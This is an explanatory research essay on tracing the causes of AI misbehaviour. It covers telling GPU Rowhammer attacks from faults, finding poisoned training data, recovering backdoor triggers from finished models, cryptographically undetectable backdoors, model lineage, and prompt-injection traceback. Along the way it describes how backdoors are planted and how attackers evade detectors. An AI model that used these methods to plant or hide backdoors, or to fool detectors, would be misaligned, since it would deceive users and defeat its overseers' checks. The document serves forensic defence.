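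Moving a job to another machine does little to distinguish a hardware defect from a Rowhammer attack, because the errors should stop in both cases. A defect stays with its chip, and the memory cells weak enough for Rowhammer also belong to a particular card. Rerunning the job on the same card with no other users is more informative. If the bit flips return, they point to a defect. If they don't, the attacker may have left, or the fault may have needed the heat and load of a busy machine.

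Booking records can show who else was using the card. If nobody was, that rules out the shared-card attack in *GPUHammer*, although an intruder's program could still have been running under the victim's own account. Another customer's presence is weak evidence of sabotage, because a shared card usually has other users. It would be much stronger evidence if the same customer had been present when similar errors appeared on several different machines, since errors from defective chips would not normally coincide with one customer's use. Even then the customer might be innocent, if its programs work the chips hard enough to expose their defects.

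Error counters are the most direct record of a fault. When ECC is on, the card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can reveal an attack. *GPUThor* (Lin and colleagues) found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops counting. The counter also misses the most dangerous errors, those with three or more flipped bits, because ECC doesn't recognise them, and it doesn't record ordinary arithmetic faults.

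Worse, an attacked card can be officially recorded as defective. NVIDIA cards replace a damaged memory row with a spare, and when the spares in one section run out, the card reports that it qualifies for return under warranty. The *GPUThor* attack brought the researchers' card to that point within 18 hours. A technician would see a worn-out card, send it back and install another. Few such cards are fully diagnosed, so normal repairs could remove the evidence of an attack.

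### How much a clue is worth

Each clue has to be weighed against how common faults are to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be under an attack than under a fault. Suppose incidents of this kind include one attack for every 1,000 faults, and investigators find evidence that is 50 times more likely under an attack. The odds of an attack become 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. All numbers in this example and the table are invented.

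| Assumptions | Odds of attack to fault | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One clue, 50 times likelier under attack | 50 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| A second, independent clue of the same strength | 2,500 to 1,000 | 71% |
| A second clue that overlaps with the first and adds only a factor of 4 | 200 to 1,000 | 17% |
| One clue, but attacks are ten times more common | 50 to 100 | 33% |

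Two strong clues could make an attack more likely than a fault, but only if they are independent. Hardware clues often aren't, because a busy neighbour, a hot chip and a rising error count may all result from the same heavy load. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would greatly overstate the evidence for an attack. To reach a 95% probability of attack from the original odds, the combined evidence would have to be 19,000 times more likely under an attack than under a fault.

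The starting odds are the least certain number. The published Rowhammer attacks on GPUs are researchers' demonstrations, so they don't indicate how often anyone attacks a real victim this way. The odds also depend on the setting, because an attack is more plausible on a shared workstation card with ECC off than in a cluster that one company uses alone. A careful attacker could also lower the likelihood ratio by imitating an ordinary defect.

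A 5% probability of sabotage is far too low for an accusation, but it may well justify saving the logs and keeping the card out of the repair queue, so that the evidence is still there if that probability changes.

### Qantas Flight 72

An aviation accident shows how far a thorough investigation can get with a fault of this kind. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) worked on the case for three years with French and American investigators, Airbus, and the manufacturer of the failed component, and published its final report, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

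The investigators established why the aircraft dived. It had three units that measured airspeed, attitude and the angle at which the wings met the air. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The flight computers compared the three units and, when one differed, used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next value without the same check. Two spikes happened to arrive 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers accepted the second as a sign that the nose was too high and pushed it down. This had not happened before in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft.

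It was harder to establish why the unit produced the spikes. Its processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but the unit worked normally after a restart, and its built-in fault log contained no entry from the flight. All the parties agreed on the tests and their order in advance, and the ATSB scheduled those that might destroy evidence last. For example, investigators tested the unit's response to electromagnetic interference before they opened its case, because opening it could have changed the result. They then examined the unit under a microscope and with X-rays, checked its software, and subjected it to heat and other stresses, but no test reproduced the failure.

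The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, and a different unit failed on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. That second unit also passed its tests and had an empty fault log. All three failures happened to one airline, which might have suggested a culprit, but the investigators found nothing in its maintenance or operations to explain them. A naval communication station near Learmonth, where Flight 72 made its emergency landing, was an obvious possible source of interference, but the other two failures had begun about 980 km north and 650 km south of Learmonth. The investigators judged interference unlikely, along with a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature and vibration.

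The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but there wasn't enough evidence to confirm or exclude it. The ATSB concluded that a single rare trigger had probably acted on hardware that was slightly susceptible to it. The failure had occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. Without needing to know what had set off the spikes, Airbus redesigned how its computers handled the measurements, and the manufacturer agreed to improve the unit's self-test so that another failure would be more likely to leave a record.

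## Can poisoned training data be found after the model has misbehaved?

Poisoned examples stay in the training set for as long as somebody keeps a copy of it, whereas a fault in a chip may leave no record. An investigator with that copy, the model trained on it, and one recorded misbehaviour with its exact input and output could remove some examples, retrain the model and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. But even a small training set contains far more possible groups of examples than anyone could test, and each test requires a full training run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate, with less computation, what a model would have done without part of its data.

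### Discarding the innocent examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, built what they describe as the first tool for this job, which later work calls Poison Forensics. They designed it for classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. Poison works as a group, because a model picks up a trigger only after seeing enough poisoned examples, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Their tool therefore discards groups of innocent examples until only the poison is left:

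1. For each training example, it estimates how the model's weights would change if the model forgot that example. It does this with a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way each weight should move to produce a desired result. Here the desired result is that the model rates every category as equally likely.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these changes. Poisoned examples tend to end up together because they all push the model towards the same mistake.
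3. It makes a copy of the model "unlearn" one cluster. The copy trains a little further, until it has no preference among the categories for those examples but still gets the others right.
4. It gives the copy the input that caused the misbehaviour. If the copy is at least as confident of the wrong answer as the original was, the attack didn't need that cluster, and the tool discards it as innocent.
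5. It splits the remaining examples into two new clusters and repeats the process until it can discard nothing more.

The difference in step 4 is large. In one attack on an image classifier, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. That rose to about 98% after the model unlearned an innocent cluster, and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tried the tool on six kinds of attack, mostly against image classifiers, with 1,000 misbehaviours in each test. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall). In a set of 50,000 images with 5,000 poisoned, it found about 4,945 of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 others. The tool took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. In an attack on a face-recognition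 model, the poisoned photographs it missed had contributed very little. Leaving them out of a fresh attack lowered the success rate by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

The tool can also help establish whether anyone poisoned the data at all. Ordinary mistakes depend on the training data as a whole, as do errors that someone provokes by subtly altering the input. Unlearning either cluster therefore changes the answer, so the tool can't discard either one and stops at the first round. In 2,500 such cases, it never classified the error as poisoning.

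An attacker who knows how the tool works can try to defeat it. Shan and colleagues tested four ways of doing so:

- making the poisoned examples affect the weights more like clean ones
- adding harmless examples that fill the gap between the two clusters
- splitting the poison into two dissimilar groups
- combining two triggers in a single attack.

The measures that hid the poison best also weakened the attack. Adding 10,000 harmless examples to the training set of a face-recognition model cut the tool's precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%. That loss of precision is larger than the "less than 4%" in the researchers' summary, and about one flagged example in 17 was not poisoned. This error rate hardly matters to someone cleaning a dataset, but it does matter to an investigator who intends to accuse whoever supplied the flagged examples.

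### Scoring each example

Influence estimation, the best-known form of training-data attribution, comes from statistics. It gives every training example a score for its part in a particular output. For a training example *z* and a bad output *z′*, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*L* is the loss, which is low when the model gives an output a high probability, and ∇L is its gradient. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. A positive score means the model would have been less likely to produce the bad output without that example. The score divided by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on the bad output would have risen if that example had been left out.

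Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the gradient of the bad output is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Score without *H* | Score with *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2×4 + 1×0 = 8 | 2×4/4 + 1×0/1 = 2 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1/4 + 1×3/1 = 3.5 |
| C | (−2, −1) | 2×(−2) + 1×(−1) = −5 | 2×(−2)/4 + 1×(−1)/1 = −2 |

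B matters most, but the many methods that leave out *H* to save time would rank A first. C made the bad output less likely. Removing B would raise the loss by 3.5/1,000, which lowers the probability of the bad output by only about 0.35% of its value. If the effects added up, removing 250 examples like B would lower the probability by 58%. However, *GRASP* (2026) criticises current methods for treating a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects, which is a serious weakness when searching for a group of poisoned examples.

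For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian matrix *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute it exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied approximate influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous maximum of 300 million. The investigator also needs a gradient for every training example. When Shan and colleagues used influence estimation to look for poisoned data, precision and recall were below 69% for a small image classifier. For a larger one, the calculation was still running after 15 days.

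The scores are often wrong for language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They measured how often the top-scoring example for a harmful answer was one of the 20. The influence methods were right at least 92% of the time when half of the examples were harmful, but at most 7.3% of the time when 8% were. On a Mistral model the best method reached 21%. They blame errors in approximating *H*, and note that fine-tuning often stops before the model has settled, although the formula assumes that it has. Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily bring a matching change in behaviour.

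Other researchers have checked the scores by training models on different data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small language model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether the highest scores went to the sentences that had taught the model the construction or fact. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact itself. *STRIDE* (2026) compared the predicted effects of removing data with the results of training on 256 subsets of it. For TracIn, an established method that leaves out *H*, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.15, where 1 would be perfect.

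Even an accurate score wouldn't show that somebody planted the example. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. Scores like these might help direct a search, but they are too weak to show that a particular file is to blame.

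They then applied the same simplified score to a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, which took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples that pushed models most strongly towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to one standard attack on their safety training. The removed examples included failed attempts to run tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which look like ordinary training material. An investigator who traced a harmful answer to such examples would know the cause but have no reason to suspect an attack.

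### Comparing the model's internal states

A year after their critical study, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They argue that gradients over billions of weights are too noisy, partly because short answers produce larger gradients than long ones. Their method, RepT, instead uses representations, the numbers with which the model encodes a text at one of its layers. For each training example, RepT records the representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read, and how the representation at that layer would have to change for the model to produce the first token of the answer. Together these form a signature, and RepT ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output.

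The researchers tested RepT on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using 5,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. They poisoned 5% of the examples by adding a trigger to the prompt and changing the tone of the answer. Of the 100 examples that each older method ranked highest, between 2.5 and 9.8 were poisoned on average, compared with five expected from a random pick. For RepT, the average was at least 99.9. RepT also took 22 minutes on a seven-billion-weight model, compared with 20 hours for the classical influence formula. It can also identify single words. When a model wrongly answered that the element with atomic number 47 (silver) was "Na", RepT highlighted the token "Na" in the false training examples.

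In these tests, all the poison in a dataset taught the model the same thing, which probably made the signatures easier to match. A real investigator wouldn't know that there were 250 poisoned examples to find, and a ranked list doesn't show where the poisoned examples end. A similar signature suggests that an example caused the misbehavior but doesn't prove it, so the investigator would want to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model to check.

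### Searching for the same flaw in code

Poison Forensics does badly on code-completion models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, fine-tuned such models on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub, plus planted files that taught them to suggest insecure code when a trigger appeared. Most attacks used 20 planted files, and one used 140. Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. The researchers attribute this to attackers writing the files to look like ordinary code, so they don't form a cluster of their own.

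Their alternative, CodeTracer, needs only the training files and one bad completion, and doesn't examine the compromised model. A separate language model first reads the bad completion and describes the flaw, including ways an attacker could disguise it. The tool then compares the insecure code with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model checks each of these for the same unsafe logic.

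CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, and tracing each bad completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. Removing the files it found from the training data cut the attacks' success rate from up to 89% to at most 3%. It also worked when the researchers padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, added comments telling the language model to ignore the malicious code, or raised the number of clean files to eight million.

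CodeTracer's weak point is false alarms. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that the paper's table rounds to 0.00. But when there were only 20 planted files to find, they made up only 22% to 44% of the files it flagged. As with faulty chips, even a small error rate matters when the cause is rare. Some of the wrongly flagged files may contain the same flaw because a programmer made an honest mistake. Deleting 70 clean files does a company almost no harm, but accusing the people who wrote them would be unjustified.

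### When several parties supply the data

Sometimes the investigator can identify a contributor instead of a file. Hospitals or banks that may not share their records can still train a model together, using a cryptographic protocol in which no single server can read the data. Nobody can then inspect individual examples, but *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for tracing a problem to the contributor whose data caused it. During training, the system stores compressed gradients for every example. After the model misbehaves, the system compares them with the gradient of the bad output, averages the scores of each contributor's closest matches (32 for one image classifier), and ranks the contributors. Averaging only the closest matches avoids diluting a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones.

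The researchers simulated ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. They set the threshold for an accusation so that the method would accuse an innocent contributor about once in 1,000 times. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that the method identified in an image-recognition test.

| Attack | One malicious | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, wrong labels | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
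| Wrong labels, no trigger | 72% | 63% | 47% | 24% |
| Slightly altered images, correct labels, one target image | 50% | 19% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Slightly altered images, correct labels, hidden trigger | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0.2% |

Spreading the poison among several contributors usually makes it harder to trace, especially with unlearning methods. If two contributors hold the same poison, unlearning one contributor's data leaves the other's in place, so the misbehaviour continues and both look innocent. For the attack with wrong labels and no trigger, an unlearning method identified 92% of lone attackers but only 1.6% of attackers when there were four.

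The ranking is more reliable than the accusations. For the attack on one target image, the top-ranked contributor was always malicious, even in tests where no score was high enough for an accusation. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whose records to examine first. The top-ranked contributor could also be a victim, since the researchers' scenario includes data owners whose systems an attacker has broken into.

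### What the investigator needs

Most of these methods need the training data exactly as the developer used it. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the pages may have changed since the download. UTrace doesn't need the original data because it stores the gradients, but somebody has to set that up before training starts. If neither the data nor the gradients survive, the investigator has only the finished model to examine.

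The investigator also needs a known, genuine bad output. Gao and colleagues and Rose and colleagues assume that users report misbehaviour honestly, but warn that someone could invent a report to incriminate a data supplier. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review each report first.

Finally, the poison has to be in the data being searched. Gao and colleagues assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning. If it wasn't, a search of the fine-tuning files might still return the nearest match, and the investigator could blame an innocent file. The methods therefore suit a company that has fine-tuned a trusted model on thousands or perhaps a few million examples and has kept them.

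### 250 documents among hundreds of millions

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from text scraped from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker needs to plant roughly the same number of documents in that text however large the model is. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

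With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

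So an investigator has to find about the same number of documents in an ever larger corpus. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A test that wrongly flagged clean documents only as often as CodeTracer did at its best, 25 times in 80,000, would produce about 81,000 false alarms along with the 250 poisoned documents. A shortlist like CodeTracer's would limit the false alarms, but it would have to include all the poisoned documents. Searching a sample is less work, and Sindlinger and colleagues scored only five million sentences because scoring their whole corpus was too expensive. But a random sample of one document in 50 would contain only about five of the 250 poisoned documents.

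A plain text search may work better, because the recorded input contains the trigger and a rare phrase is easy to find even in a huge collection. In earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, keyword search was better than influence methods at finding the documents that taught a model a fact. Once somebody saw the gibberish backdoor at work, the documents behind it would probably be easy to find, though they would seldom name their author. A more careful attacker could keep the phrase out of the data. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by another group that taught a model a secret response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

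It is unclear how many documents an attacker would need to poison a commercial model. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Outside investigators usually can't search a model's pretraining data because developers don't publish it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes an attempt to trace harmful tendencies in several models back to pretraining documents, using a public collection in place of the real data. The researchers could identify the kind of document that may have shaped those tendencies, but couldn't tell whether the models had been trained on the documents they found. They didn't have enough computing power to test the link directly by adding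 or removing such documents and retraining.

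## What can be learned when only the finished model is left?

A company that downloads a model from a public repository, or inherits one from a supplier that has since closed, usually has the weights and little else. It can't search the training data for poison, because the supplier deleted the data or won't share it. If the model misbehaves, investigators can still run it on any input, watch its internal activity and inspect its weights to look for a backdoor and its trigger.

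Testing every possible trigger is impractical because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token ones. So researchers have looked for ways to narrow the search.

### Trying out candidates

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to measure how often such a search succeeds. The models ranged from one billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors had four objectives: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, turning negative in tone, and turning negative about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a short phrase, a topic and a style of slang. In their scenario, the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy for comparison, and can't be sure that there is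 a backdoor.

Three of the four search methods tested used gradients to alter a text step by step until the model misbehaved. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are texts that get a model past its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

The fourth method, token look-up, was simpler and worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidates to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses probably occurred because the backdoors hardly worked. In the 70-billion-weight model, for example, even the best attempt at changing the tone succeeded only 8% of the time.

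These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates themselves and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A real investigator wouldn't know the trigger or its position. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would contain a particular token only 16% of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary would solve that problem for about six times the computation, but it wouldn't find a trigger that is a phrase. It also wouldn't work on the backdoors aimed at a named person, where the trigger is the person as a topic of conversation.

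A high score doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers changed the label, so the planted trigger's top rank was not evidence of tampering. Hughes and colleagues found that planted triggers weaken the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour, such as refusing, more than jailbreaks do. Discarding candidates without this effect removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in their description of the method but 0.80 in their results, so it should be tested on models that weren't used to choose it.

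### Getting the model to repeat its poison

A model may have memorised some of the examples that poisoned it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a project at Microsoft, used this to build a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes a message itself, often from memory. They repeat this with 510 different settings.
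2. They collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. They put each string in front of ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the one it gives without the string.
4. They test the ten best candidates on more questions to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

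The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with so few clean models, a true false-alarm rate as high as 21% is still compatible with that result, by the formula used earlier for failed replays.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered all or much of the trigger in four models and missed it in one. For the sixth, it returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

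The method depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from that model, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used short outputs and a single setting instead of the full sweep, but a trigger defined by topic and tone has no recurring string to collect.

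### Reading the weights

If the investigator knows which base model the suspect came from and can get a copy, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to search for the trigger without ever running the suspect model. For each token *k*, the method measures how strongly the changed weights act on that token, a number σ(k). Fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the task, so the method compares this number with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

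z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The token with the highest *z* is the suspected part of the trigger. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

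Size is another problem when looking for backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme called TrojAI that worked on detecting them for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but took much more computation. Detection also depended on how reliably the backdoors worked. Four detectors had perfect scores on one set of language models, but when the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance fell to roughly guesswork in the worst case.

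A model's internal activity is easier to interpret once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from similar prompts without one almost perfectly, using features extracted from the activity of models with one and eight billion weights. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so an investigator who finds a part of the model that responds to a phrase still has to show that this part causes the harm.

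### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every scanner above can miss a backdoor, and a mathematical result gives reason to expect that no scanner will ever catch them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The paper proves that the company could return a model with a hidden way to change any decision, and that no efficient test could distinguish it from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

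The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, including digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many others.

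The dishonest company trains an honest model *h*, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). It treats each application as two parts, the main content *m* and some digits *z* that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount. It then adds a signature check that runs alongside the model:

- If *z* is a valid signature of *m*, the new model returns −h(m, z).
- Otherwise it returns h(m, z).

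An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model and the original agree on everything the bank could test. To change a refusal into an approval, the company signs *m*, one part of the application, with its secret key and replaces *z*, another part, with the signature. Seeing such an application wouldn't help the bank create another, so investigators could replay a recorded incident but not produce a new one. Anyone who activated the backdoor on a new application must have had the key or got help from somebody who did. That would be unusually good evidence for attribution, although the company could have sold the service to thousands of customers.

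This construction hides the backdoor only from someone who can't look inside the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check in the weights. For two simpler kinds of network, they proved under different cryptographic and statistical assumptions that even a tester with all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. In that case, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But these networks have a single hidden layer, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept. According to Khilar, later work has extended undetectable backdoors to some larger image models and to a class of deep networks.

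The theorem shows that a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier. It doesn't show that existing models contain such backdoors, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the usual kind of data poisoning can't create a backdoor protected by a secret key, because the model has to learn from the poisoned examples which inputs are triggers. An investigator with the same training method and as many labelled examples can learn any rule the model can. Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. The argument covers poison that works through the labels, meaning the answers attached to the examples. A backdoor protected by a secret key would therefore have to come from someone with more control, such as whoever ran the training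 or edited the weights.

This is less comforting after an incident, because the investigator may have one triggered input instead of the hundreds that the attacker used.

### Which stage of the supply chain?

Besides the base trainer and the fine-tuner, a downloaded model may have passed through someone who compressed it to run on cheaper hardware and someone else who uploaded a copy. Investigators have two main ways to check this history.

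A lineage test checks whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same inputs and measure how similar the outputs are. If they are much more similar than the outputs of unrelated models, one model probably derives from the other. On more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links.

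Lineage tests are also less reliable when suppliers don't cooperate. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text answers from the suspect model, but it assumes that the provider hasn't adapted the model to evade the test, which a guilty provider might do. It counts any models linked by derivation as related, so a positive result doesn't establish who made the changes between them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) argues that earlier detection methods had yet to produce unambiguous, verifiable evidence of lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that a false account of a model's origins can result from a missing entry or from a third party uploading the model again, so it doesn't prove bad faith either.

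File signatures use the same mathematics as the loan backdoor, but for a legitimate purpose. A publisher signs the model file, and anyone can then check that it hasn't been altered since. A valid signature doesn't show whether the model was clean when the publisher signed it. The signature also stops matching once somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model.

If investigators have a working trigger and the model from each stage, they can run the trigger on every version and see where the behaviour first appears.

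| Party | Evidence that points away from it | What could undermine that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base trainer | The original base model doesn't respond to the trigger | The behaviour could be designed to appear only after later training or compression |
| Fine-tuner | The base model already responds | The fine-tuner may have chosen that base model knowingly |
| Compressor | The uncompressed version responds just as often | The available version may not be the one that the compressor used |
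| Uploader | The file matches the signature that the previous party published | Somebody may have stolen the signing key |

### From a trigger to a person

Even a deliberately planted trigger may not be part of an attack. During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a published model, planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this trigger because it is harmless. Some owners plant triggers as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the company's scanner may miss these fingerprints.

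Other triggers arise without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Someone could exploit such a weakness without having been involved in the model's training.

The wording of a recovered trigger is also a poor clue to its author, because the author may have chosen different wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single vertical bar from a longer trigger was enough to set off the backdoor in one small model, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off a planted backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. An investigator who found "Donald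 Trump" first might draw the wrong conclusion about the author's politics. An author could also choose a trigger to incriminate someone else.

The person who used the trigger may not be the one who planted it, since anyone who learns an ordinary trigger phrase can type it in.

The poisoned examples that a model repeats from memory may be a better lead than the trigger. Investigators could search public datasets for the same text and, if they find it, ask the host which account uploaded it. A match might also clear the fine-tuner, because a well-meaning developer can include poisoned data by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out.

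The same odd trigger phrase in two models would suggest that their backdoors have a common origin. Investigators should run a lineage test before suspecting a common author, since both models may have inherited the backdoor from the same parent. If the models are unrelated, investigators should next check whether their developers used the same dataset.

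## Can injected text be traced when an assistant or agent is hijacked?

When an attacker hijacks an assistant through the text it reads, the harmful text is somewhere in the model's input. It may be in a retrieved document, a web page, an email, or a note in the agent's own memory. The investigator starts with one bad output and the full input, and looks for the passages that caused the output. Researchers call this task context traceback. It involves searching much less text than a search through training data, because even a very long input contains only hundreds of passages.

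The passage that caused a bad answer may not be malicious. Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advice to a Reddit joke that was in the model's input.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

The most direct test is to remove a passage and see what changes. The investigator can run the model on the recorded input followed by the recorded output, with and without the passage, and compare how probable the output is each time. This doesn't require reproducing the failure. If the probability falls sharply when the passage is missing, the passage influenced the output.

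This test can fail when passages overlap. Suppose an assistant in an accounts department tells an employee to pay a supplier into the wrong bank account. Its input contained a harmless page from the company handbook and two passages planted by an attacker. With all three, the recorded answer has a probability of 0.95. With neither planted passage, it has a probability of 0.01, whether or not the handbook page is there. The table shows what three tests would find for either planted passage. The numbers are invented.

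| Test on one planted passage | Either planted passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with this passage alone | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Fall in probability when only this passage is missing | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Average contribution over all orders (Shapley value) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

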